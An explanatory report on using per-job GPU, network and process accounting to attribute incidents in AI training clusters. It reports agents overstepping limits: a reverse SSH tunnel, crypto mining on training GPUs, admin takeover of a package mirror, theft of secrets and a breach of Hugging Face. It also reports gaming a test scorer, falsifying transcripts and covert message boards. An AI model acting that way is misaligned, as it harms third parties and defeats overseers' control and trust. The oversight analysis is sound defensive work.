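# Per-job accounting of GPU use, network traffic and processes in AI training clusters as an oversight tool

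## What a training cluster does and what can be counted in it

Resource accounting means recording who used which part of a shared computer system, how much of it, and when. Supercomputing centres use these records to divide machine time among users, and cloud companies use them to bill customers. AI developers train their models on the same kind of system, a cluster of many machines joined by a fast network. In much of this training, the model now works as an agent. It writes a command, a machine runs it, and the output goes back to the model as input for its next step. An agent that can run code can also use processors or network connections that nobody meant it to use, and the accounting records are one place where this might show.

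Suppose a server in such a cluster connects to an unknown internet address. The firewall logs the time, the server and the number of bytes. Thousands of copies of the model are running at that moment, each on its own task, and someone has to find out which of them made the connection. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on Alibaba's ROME model, recounts that the engineers training it had to solve a problem of this kind. Knowing the server can still leave thousands of candidates. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its agents' code, where a single machine has held at least 3,200 isolated environments at once.

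### One episode from start to finish

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt at one task is called an episode or a rollout, and the full sequence of actions and responses is called a trajectory. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's episodes in enough detail to trace one through the machines. The task is to repair a software fault, and it comes with a description of the fault, a copy of the code, a set of tests and an image, which is a packaged file system holding the programs the task needs.

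The training program begins by requesting a sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's code will run. Amazon places its sandboxes on a pool of 378 ordinary CPU servers and by default reserves two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory for each sandbox. The server fetches the sandbox's image over the network unless it already has a copy, so an episode uses bandwidth and disk before the agent acts. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, timed the training of a small model on 32 GPUs and found that setting up environments took 15% of an average training step. In steps where some environments failed, set-up took 78% of the time spent on episodes.

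The model then produces its first command on an inference server, a machine that holds a copy of the weights on its GPUs and generates text from them. Generation took 54% of the step in the same measurements. Arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads the conversation so far, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes new text. Tasks with many short turns tend to involve proportionally more reading and tasks with long reasoning more writing, so two ordinary episodes can load the same GPU quite differently.

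The command then goes to the sandbox, which runs it and sends back the output. On software tasks this repeats for 30 to 50 turns. Each exchange is small, from kilobytes to a few megabytes. The sandbox uses processor time, memory and disk, but Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. At DeepSeek about 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. A waiting sandbox therefore has a full allocation (the capacity reserved for it) but almost no utilisation (the share of that capacity in use).

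Some commands need something from outside the sandbox, typically a software library. Clusters provide these through shared services such as a package mirror, a local server that passes on copies of public packages. DeepSeek's system lets the training program give a task access to the mirror for Python packages but not the one for JavaScript. Amazon's current set-up for software tasks blocks all outgoing traffic. Blocking outbound access can change test results, as it did for 11 of 500 reference solutions. Outbound traffic can therefore be a legitimate part of the work, so its presence alone proves little. If a mirror fetches a missing package from the internet for a sandbox, the firewall logs the mirror's address, so the log doesn't show which sandbox made the request.

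When the agent stops, the training program extracts its changes to the code, applies them in a second sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there, which again uses processor time. Other tasks need a language model as the judge, so grading them also uses GPUs. Gao and colleagues reserved four GPUs for a judge, found that they were 7.4% utilised on average, and moved the judge to a serverless platform, which supplies machines only for as long as each call lasts. Part of an episode's work then happens on machines outside the training run's own allocation.

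The last component is the trainer, which runs on its own GPUs, computes new weights from a batch of scored episodes and sends them to the inference servers. Each transfer is 61 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters, far more than the traffic between model and sandbox. Most of Amazon's runs split 16 GPUs evenly between trainer and inference. ROME's training framework instead reassigns some inference GPUs to the trainer for each update and then returns them to inference, so a record of what a GPU on that cluster was used for must include the time.

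A cluster's layout helps narrow down what caused a connection to an unknown address. DeepSeek keeps its GPU servers and sandboxes on separate networks, and one gateway is the only permitted route between them. The agents' code is supposed to run only on the sandbox side. If the connection came from a sandbox server, any of thousands of episodes could have made it. The same connection from a GPU server would suggest a breach of the separation, or a cause unrelated to an agent.

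### How jobs, episodes and policy versions fit together

A scheduler is the software that assigns machines to units of work, called jobs. A training run is typically one job. Amazon's 122 runs created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, about 26,000 per run, with up to 11,858 existing at one time. One job therefore contains many episodes. Each of Amazon's episodes uses one sandbox for the work and another for the grading, and each sandbox runs many processes.

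The nesting is not always exact. Amazon's system can reuse a grading sandbox up to eight times, which puts several episodes into one container. A sandbox can also keep running after the program that requested it has ended. In one stress test, there were at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agent slots to use them, and any resources those extra sandboxes consumed belonged to no current episode. DeepSeek has separated the episode from the GPU job. Its scheduler can take the GPUs away from a training run while the episodes stay frozen on other machines, then continue them when the run gets GPUs back.

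In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A policy version is the policy's exact weights at one moment, and every update by the trainer creates a new version. A checkpoint is a policy version that the trainer has saved to storage. Trainers usually save only some versions, and nobody can re-run an unsaved one later to see whether it would behave the same way.

A policy version serves many episodes at once, because all the inference servers that have loaded it answer requests from whichever episodes are running. An episode may also pass through several versions, so versions do not form a level in the hierarchy of jobs, episodes and sandboxes. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes a cautious arrangement in which an inference worker keeps one version until all its current episodes have finished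 or moved elsewhere. The system described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which trained an open model, replaced the model's weights mid-episode as soon as new ones were ready, and discarded episodes that had run through too many versions. Accounts built from the training data alone would miss these discarded episodes, even though their commands had run.

Developers already record versions because learning from stale episodes can destabilise training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes tagging each trajectory with the version that generated it. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) records the version for every token, a fragment of text about the size of a word. The per-token record is more useful for oversight. If an episode ran through five versions, a per-token record can still link the command that opened the connection to the version that wrote it, whereas a single tag doesn't show whether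 the command came before or after an update.

### Accounts for sharing and for billing

Slurm, a widely used scheduler on supercomputers, can log every job and every separately launched step of a job, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, the documentation from its developer, SchedMD. It records this use under an association, which is a combination of cluster, account and user name. A centre can use the records to enforce quotas. It can also switch on enforcement that refuses jobs from anyone without a valid association, which gives it a modest defence against misuse.

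The other use is fair share. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* defines it as the difference between the portion of the machine promised to a user and the amount that user has consumed. NC State's *How Job Priority Works* explains that anyone who has used less than their share moves up the queue. By default, past use fades from the calculation with a half-life of seven days. This works for scheduling, but an investigator would need the underlying job records, which stay in the database until the operator purges them.

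To compare jobs that use different things, Slurm can convert each one into a single number:

$$B = \sum_r w_r a_r$$

Here $a_r$ is the amount of resource $r$ allocated to the job and $w_r$ is a weight that the centre chooses. In an example from SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, a processor has weight 1 and a gigabyte of memory has weight 0.25, so a job with one processor and 8 GB counts as 1 + 2 = 3. The formula uses only allocations, so a job that holds eight GPUs for an hour gets the same number whether they train a model, mine cryptocurrency or stand idle.

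The list of resources Slurm tracks also has gaps. By default it covers processors, memory, energy, nodes and disk. Operators have to add GPUs explicitly, and they can also add an entry for the cluster's internal interconnect. Slurm has no entry for traffic to outside addresses, which is the kind at issue in the case of the unknown connection.

Cloud customers keep accounts to divide a bill. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, splits the price of a shared machine between the containers or Slurm jobs on it, and bases each Slurm job's share on what the job requested. In one of its examples, three teams share seven slices of GPU, and the organisation wants to know who is using what, what it costs and where the waste is. Since October 2025, customers can attach up to 50 custom labels to each pod, the unit in which the container scheduler Kubernetes starts work. *Split Cost Allocation Data for Amazon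 EKS supports Kubernetes labels* (2025) suggests labels such as cost centre and business unit. A label could presumably also hold an episode's identifier, but a finance department has no reason to ask for one.

### What oversight needs beyond a bill

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such records to oversee AI. Cloud providers would keep them for regulators, partly so that investigators could attribute an incident after the fact. The paper argued that data mostly already held by providers can show what type of work a customer is running and how much computing the customer has used. It also listed evasion among the unsolved problems. The proposal tracks use by customer, but in the case of the unknown address the customer is already known to be the developer. Investigators need to identify the episode, and Slurm's account records can't do that because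 every agent in a run acts under the account of whoever submitted the job.

Keeping records honest is harder than making them granular. Users of a billing meter may want to pay less, but they seldom control the machine it runs on. Amazon's agents run their commands as root, with full administrative rights inside the sandbox, so a record kept there is reliable only if the agent refrains from tampering with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. Records can also mislead without dishonesty. Yan and colleagues tested six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet because the software that created them had never installed the matching rules. (It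 now refuses the label unless it installs them.) Oversight therefore needs measurements, preferably taken from outside the sandbox, because a label shows only what was intended.

Per-job totals can also hide events that are small but important for oversight. Slurm stores a job's billing figure as a whole number, and the rounding doesn't matter for billing. For oversight, an amount small enough to be lost in rounding may be exactly what needs to be detected. A ten-kilobyte message to an unknown address is about one six-millionth the size of a single 61 GB transfer of weights. It would be unnoticeable in any total for the job, yet it could be enough to leak a password.

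An investigator with these records has three separate tasks: detecting an unusual event, attributing it to a source and finding its cause. The firewall alert detects the connection to the unknown address but leaves thousands of possible sources. Attributing the connection to the job, episode and policy version responsible requires matching the firewall's timestamps and addresses against the training system's identifiers. Even a perfect match does not establish the cause. The agent may have decided to make the connection, or it may have installed an ordinary package whose set-up script contacts its maker's server, and the byte counts could be identical in both cases.

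Explaining an incident means telling such causes apart, which requires examining the training itself. The Decoder reports that METR treats this as a separate area of investigation from the facts of an incident, and asks, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If the episode that made the connection also earned a good score, training may have made its behaviour more likely before anyone reads the alert. In measurements by Gao and colleagues, a training step took about six minutes, so the model was updated about ten times an hour.

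## Two incidents traced from network alerts back to AI agents

Alibaba and OpenAI have each published an account of tracing unexplained activity on their networks to AI agents they were training or testing. Alibaba's account is two paragraphs in a long paper. OpenAI's is a 37-page report, and METR, which evaluates AI models, independently investigated part of the same events. In both cases, ordinary security tools raised the alerts, and people then had to trace them to the agents.

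### ROME: from the firewall to the tool calls

ROME is a model that Alibaba's researchers trained on more than a million trajectories to write and run code. Its agents worked in sandboxes, and a small proxy program controlled which outside addresses each sandbox could reach. The first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall. *Let It Flow* reports that the team met urgently early one morning because the firewall had flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. These included attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

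The team first suspected a conventional security problem, such as misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with telemetry (automatic measurements) from their own systems and with the training program's traces of each episode. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with specific episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the network activity.

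The attribution depends mostly on those logs. With so many episodes running at once, a match in time only narrows the search, while a logged command that opens the flagged connection is much more direct evidence. The passage includes none of these log entries, so readers cannot check the match.

In the case the team called most striking, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Such a connection starts inside the network and lets whoever is at the other end send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The team also found that GPU capacity meant for training had been used for mining. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was part of the assigned tasks.

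The account omits most of the numbers an overseer would want. The team gathered and statistically analysed the logs from its whole dataset, but the passage doesn't include a count of the episodes involved, so there could have been a handful or thousands. It also omits the number of GPU-hours used for mining and the time from the first alert to the match. It doesn't cover how the traffic got past the sandboxes' own network rules, or whether the proxy had logged it. A proxy log organised by sandbox might have made the comparison of timestamps unnecessary.

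The passage also does not identify the policy versions. This is surprising, because ROME's training framework, like others, must track the version number each sample started from to discard stale samples. With those numbers, the team could have checked whether the behaviour appeared at some point in training and whether it became more common afterwards.

Press accounts have filled some of these gaps with details that the paper doesn't support. The story spread widely in March 2026, after the founder of another AI company posted an excerpt online. A post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC lists heavy GPU use among the warning signs that led researchers to investigate. Currency's *AI spending money* adds hot processors and electricity consumption. The paper states that the team "also observed" the diverted GPU capacity, but doesn't indicate which record revealed it. The Block's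 *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* gives the correct order, with the firewall alerts first and the comparison with training traces afterwards. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The case is therefore decent evidence that firewall logs and training traces can together expose an agent, but not that GPU accounting would have caught the mining.

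### OpenAI: the alerts of May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents also ran their code in sandboxes. Most had no direct route to the internet and installed software through Artifactory, a package mirror that OpenAI hosted. In its technical report, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks it had designed these controls to address, so it had recognised the attribution problem before the incident.

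In May, during training runs, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory. By 26 May, some had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using it as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't specify which records the team was looking at or describe any response.

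The omission also mattered because the model that later drove the attack was in training while the board existed. In a retrospective review, OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels like this one during training, and that training had reinforced the behavior. If staff had tied the activity to particular episodes in May, they might have been able to keep those episodes out of the training data.

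The starting date depends on which records investigators search and what they count as the start. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees, speaking at the Black Hat security conference in early August, traced the origins to 7 May. The timeline in the technical report, published three weeks later, begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research environment. In a port sweep, a program tries many machines in turn to find one that will accept a connection. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

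By this point, the activity had been detected and traced at least to the job. That was enough information to stop the run, even without knowing which agent was responsible. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a port sweep could have looked like expected behavior in a test of hacking ability. But agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the day before the alert, and they kept using them until 4 July.

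Late on 4 July, sustained heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. This outage was the closest thing to a warning from resource use in either incident. A count of requests per job might have shown the load building up before the service failed. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an account, repositories and plug-ins that nobody had authorised. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it.

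An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand what the agents' communication meant. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's timeline shows no internal alert during those days, although its network controls had blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

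The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual calls from Artifactory's roles to identity services, the systems that control accounts and permissions. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

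On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account, along with the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies had to compare their evidence to make the connection. As with any shared mirror, the hostname identified the server's owner but not a particular agent.

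OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company did not know about the breach at Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report is almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's contains code and evidence from its systems. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the history of the alerts comes largely from OpenAI itself, though it is easier to believe because much of it is unflattering to the company.

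### One login for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Sharing a credential is convenient when workloads only download packages, but it means that the service's account names, like a scheduler's, can't be used to tell agents apart. When an agent wrote a note on 12 May asking others to upload a file it was missing, a log could show when the note appeared but not which agent had written it. To identify the agent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the container's network address or the transcript in which the agent wrote the command.

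OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. This closed a route to administrator rights but did little to help trace activity to individual agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an agent re-created the message board on the rebuilt service with requests that required no login. The new messages carried no name, not even a shared one like the name on the earlier messages, which thousands of agents could use.

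If each sandbox had had its own credential, Artifactory's log would have contained something close to an episode identifier. But the agents shared credentials on the message board, and a request made with a borrowed credential would have pointed to the wrong episode. An investigator would still want to check the credential against the network address.

### Finding the agents and the checkpoints

Investigators eventually identified the agents through what they had written. METR, working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, received a copy of the main message board. Its entries, about 1.2 million in all, included many fragments of files and made up more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. OpenAI also supplied two overlapping sets of transcripts, about 1,300 in total. It found the first set, of about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging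 Face. It found the second, of 1,196, by searching ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location together with the two letters that began each message.

To test how complete their set of agents was, METR's investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had participated on the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

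OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so picking out the participants this well is impressive. But the method depended on the agents leaving distinctive text in a known place. The second search would not have found an agent that quietly sent data to an outside address without mentioning the board. The approach used for ROME would also have been harder to apply, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available, so METR had to estimate them. Some transcripts also had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of others.

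The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI said the agents hacked Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Network records of the attack would fit either explanation equally well.

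Finding every running copy of the model was a separate problem. OpenAI says that by 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down. On 28 July the company announced that it had deactivated the research prototype. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it describes as low-traffic.

OpenAI doesn't explain why this checkpoint took six days longer to find, but its low traffic may be why. A search that relies on activity will find the busiest copies first and may miss one that hardly anyone is using. An inventory of which weights are loaded on which machines would list every checkpoint regardless of its traffic. Combining that inventory with the transcripts could also show which checkpoint each agent had been running. METR's published breakdown distinguishes only between the two models.

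### What OpenAI changed, and the case for reading the reasoning

Part of OpenAI's plan is close to resource accounting. The company is setting up a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments, covering networks, accounts and permissions, and the systems that control the clusters. It is adding sensors on host machines to detect abnormal workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges. It will monitor the network connections it still permits for intrusions, data leaving, and unusual volumes of traffic. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

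The plan mentions no identifier that would tie a connection or a written file to a single episode. This may not matter much in an emergency, because staff can halt every run of an evaluation first and work out later which agents were responsible. It matters more in training, where OpenAI would want to know which episodes had already influenced the model.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Automated monitors check this reasoning and the agent's tool calls for signs of cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI says that before the incident, these monitors covered many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and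 for every workload in which its more capable Astra-class models use tools.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, who must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

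OpenAI states that its current monitoring system, had it been running at the time, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company's timeline puts the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, about nine days before the alert that led to the discovery. The agents' transcripts make this believable, as one agent described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued it.

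The estimate still benefits from hindsight, because for the retrospective review OpenAI specifically improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI doesn't make clear how much the current system relies on those improvements. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which could be high in tests of hacking ability because much of the permitted work looks like an attack.

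An extra day would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The port-sweep alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. The new rule on pausing may therefore matter as much as the new monitors, although it too leaves room for judgement. Under that rule, a responder could still have decided that the port sweep, though real, was acceptable in a hacking test.

A chain-of-thought monitor is clearly better than a firewall for attribution. It works on one agent's transcript at a time, so an alert can identify the episode without anyone matching timestamps. It may also show what the agent was trying to do. But it depends on the agent reasoning openly. METR found that these agents put great effort into disguising their tool calls but did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If a future model did conceal its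 reasoning, network records made outside its control would be more useful than its transcripts.

### Where the time went

Alibaba's delay appears to have been mainly technical. The team met as soon as the firewall raised the alert, but the alert identified only servers, so the engineers had to compare several sets of records to connect it to episodes. A shared identifier would probably have saved them much of that work, and might have let them rule out an outside intruder on the first day.

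At OpenAI, more detailed records would have changed little before July. People had seen the message board in May and had traced the port sweep to the right evaluation in June, but this information did not reach the people who needed it, or did not persuade them to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day that they "should have".

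The eleven days from 8 to 19 July look more like a technical failure. Agents were reaching the internet through a service that had permission to use it, and OpenAI reports no alert about that traffic. The first outside page they reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, an unusual destination for a package mirror. The section of Artifactory's cache that held the message board contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR estimated from an initial inspection that, excluding the messages, less than 5% of the entries came from ordinary use of the service. Even a rough count of what the mirror was storing, or a list of the addresses it was contacting, would have had a good chance of exposing the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

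## Measuring GPU use per job and dividing shared GPUs between users

A record of GPU use might have revealed the mining on ROME's training GPUs. Producing such a record takes several steps. Counters on the chip track its activity, and the driver (the software the operating system uses to control the GPU) lets other programs read them. A collector program on each machine reads the counters at intervals. Another program records which job holds which GPU, and the scheduler's database stores totals for the job. Any of these steps can miss some use or assign it to the wrong job.

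### What the counters measure

A job's allocated GPU-hours are the number of GPUs it holds multiplied by the hours it holds them. A job that holds eight GPUs for three hours is allocated 24 GPU-hours. Like Slurm's billing figure, this total needs no counter and doesn't depend on what the GPUs do.

Utilisation is the figure most people look at, usually through NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. Utilisation therefore measures how long the chip was busy, but not how much of the chip was in use. An A100 GPU has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the calculations. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that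 a job using only one SM can show 100% utilisation.

A GPU can also appear busy when its work has stopped. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on 16 GPUs at Samsung SDS. Near the end of the run, one GPU started a different shared operation from the other 15. All 16 waited for one another for three hours, while 15 of them still showed 100% utilization.

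NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) offers finer measures, including streaming multiprocessor (SM) activity. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines this as the fraction of time an SM has at least one warp (a bundle of threads that run together), averaged over all the SMs. A job that kept one of a GPU's 108 SMs active throughout would score about 1%. Sheinberg and colleagues used this measure on 319 GPUs at a university in 2024 and found that half of the jobs averaged below 5%. But a warp waiting for data still counts as active. The average also combines how many SMs were active with how long they were active, so 20% could mean that a fifth of them were active for the whole interval or that all of them were active for a fifth of it.

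Two further measures describe the kind of work a GPU is doing. Tensor activity measures the use of the circuits that multiply matrices, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. Memory activity is the fraction of cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's memory. It differs from memory use, which is the amount of memory occupied.

Together, these measurements could hint at mining. Many mining programs do integer arithmetic, which would keep the SMs active but leave the tensor circuits idle. This would look odd on a GPU that is supposed to be training a model. It might not on an inference server, where the tensor circuits spend much of the time waiting for memory while the model generates text. Memory activity might then distinguish mining from inference, although some mining algorithms also use memory heavily by design.

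Power is a cruder measure but harder to misread. Kim and colleagues measured about 940–1,040 watts per GPU on their B300s during computation, 640 during communication, 575 when the GPUs were short of data, and 135 when idle. During the three-hour deadlock, power fell to about 190 watts, while utilisation barely changed. The wattages are specific to that hardware, but their ranking is probably the same on other GPUs.

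The effect of unassigned work on each measure depends heavily on whether the GPU was idle, as the definitions imply:

| Measure | Unassigned work on an idle GPU | Unassigned work on a busy GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours allocated | No change | No change |
| Utilisation | Rises, possibly to 100% | Little change if already near 100% |
| Memory use | Rises by the size of the program and its data | Rises, unless the program reuses memory the job already holds |
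| SM activity | Rises with the number of SMs used and the time | Rises only if some SMs were free |
| Tensor activity | Rises only if the work multiplies matrices | May fall if the work displaces the model's |
| Power | Rises clearly | Changes little near the power limit |

On a busy GPU, the best evidence of diverted capacity may be the job's own speed. In the Samsung run, each GPU processed between 3,313 and 3,350 tokens per second whether the job used 4, 8 or 16 GPUs. That speed was steady enough that diverting 5% of the run's capacity would probably have been noticeable. Reinforcement learning runs at a less steady speed because some batches of episodes take much longer than others.

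### How accurate the power readings are

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that nvidia-smi's power readings on the A100 and H100 covered only 25% of the running time. Readings for the same short program on an A100 could range from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of it the sensor sampled. The readings also had an error of about 5% in either direction, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA's documentation specified 5 watts.

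NVIDIA's driver library, NVML, also provides a cumulative counter of energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter as its main measure because NVML averages its power readings over one second, which is too coarse for short stretches of work. But if the counter relies on the same sensor as the power readings, it may have some of the gaps that Yang and colleagues found. *PowerSensor3* (2025) compares NVML with an external meter on a workstation GPU. NVML's instantaneous readings agreed reasonably well with the meter's but missed the brief dips between phases of a program.

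Some supercomputers also measure power with counters outside the GPU. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes counters on the circuit boards of Frontier, a US supercomputer. In tests, they were accurate to within 5%. They give a figure for each GPU package and a total for the whole machine. The network cards appear only in the total, so some power can't be attributed to a specific component. An overseer could still use the counters' figures for each GPU to check the chip's own readings.

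### Reading the counters at intervals

*Jobstats* (Plazonic, Halverson and Comi, 2023) describes a collector at Princeton University that runs small programs called exporters on each machine. One reads each job's processor time and memory from its control group (cgroup), the Linux feature that groups processes so that the system can count their resource use together. Another reads the utilisation, memory use, power and temperature of each GPU. A central database collects these readings every 30 seconds.

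The GPU figures are gauges, which describe the moment of reading or, for utilisation, at most the last second. If an agent uses an otherwise idle GPU for a single 5-second burst, a reading every 30 seconds has about a one-in-six chance of catching it. If each reading is taken to represent 30 seconds, a burst that is caught will appear six times as long as it was. These errors tend to cancel out over many bursts, so gauges can give a decent monthly total and still be poor evidence about a single event.

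Repeated bursts are easier to catch. If 13 bursts come at random times, there is about a 90% chance that at least one reading falls during a burst.

A cumulative counter, by contrast, only goes up, like a car's odometer, so the difference between two readings includes everything that happened in between. Jobstats collects processor time this way, so it would count a 5-second burst on the processor, but it would usually miss the same burst on a GPU.

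NVML's energy counter could fill this gap. On the GPUs at Samsung, 30 seconds of idling would use about 4,050 joules. Five seconds of computing at 1,000 watts would add about 4,300 more, roughly doubling the total. But the counter wouldn't show whether the extra energy came from a short burst at full power or a weaker load that lasted all 30 seconds.

Another option is to read the gauges more often. DCGM's default interval is one second. Sheinberg and colleagues read theirs every 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval DCGM supports, which would give about 50 readings of a 5-second burst. Frequent readings help only if the collector keeps them or averages them properly. If the central database stores only the latest one-second value every 30 seconds, it will still miss most bursts.

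Missing readings can also look like real ones. Some GPUs can't take every measurement at once, so DCGM switches between groups of measurements, and at high reading rates it can return zeros. A zero may therefore mean that the GPU was idle or that DCGM was measuring something else. Missing data is easier to recognize when engineers pause DCGM's detailed measurements so that another tool can use the same counters, because the paused measurements come back blank. The pause affects every GPU that DCGM is monitoring on that machine.

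### Matching a GPU to its job

NVIDIA's counters measure a GPU but don't identify the job it is assigned to. Princeton University's *GPU Job Statistics* explains how Jobstats adds this information. At the start and end of each job, Slurm runs scripts that maintain a small file for each GPU, containing the job number and user ID. The exporter reads this file and publishes the job number alongside the GPU's measurements.

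The match can go wrong because a machine may number its GPUs in two ways. The nvidia-smi tool numbers them by their position on the PCI bus, which connects the GPUs to the rest of the machine. Linux also gives each GPU a numbered device file, and the two numbers can differ. On one of Princeton's eight-GPU machines, GPU 0 in nvidia-smi was device 2, and GPU 2 was device 0.

Suppose an administrator lists the device files in Slurm's settings in order from 0 to 7. A job that Slurm assigns to GPU 0 then gets access to device 0. But the script uses nvidia-smi to look up the identifier of GPU 0, and nvidia-smi's GPU 0 is device 2, so the script records the job there. Likewise, a job that Slurm assigns to GPU 2 runs on device 2, but the script records it under device 0. The two jobs' records are swapped, so if one job were mining cryptocurrency, an investigator would blame the other.

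The swap matters when small jobs share a machine, such as an evaluation running next to someone's experiment. It doesn't affect the total for a job that holds the whole machine, as large training runs often do. Princeton University recommends letting Slurm detect the GPUs through NVIDIA's library, which keeps the numbering consistent. An administrator can also list the device files in the right order by hand, but SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* warns that how the two numberings correspond can change when a machine restarts after a hardware or operating system change.

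A simple test is to put a known load on one GPU and check which job's record changes. NVIDIA supplies a program that generates such loads. An overseer could require this test after every restart, because a swapped record looks normal on its own.

### What Slurm's database keeps

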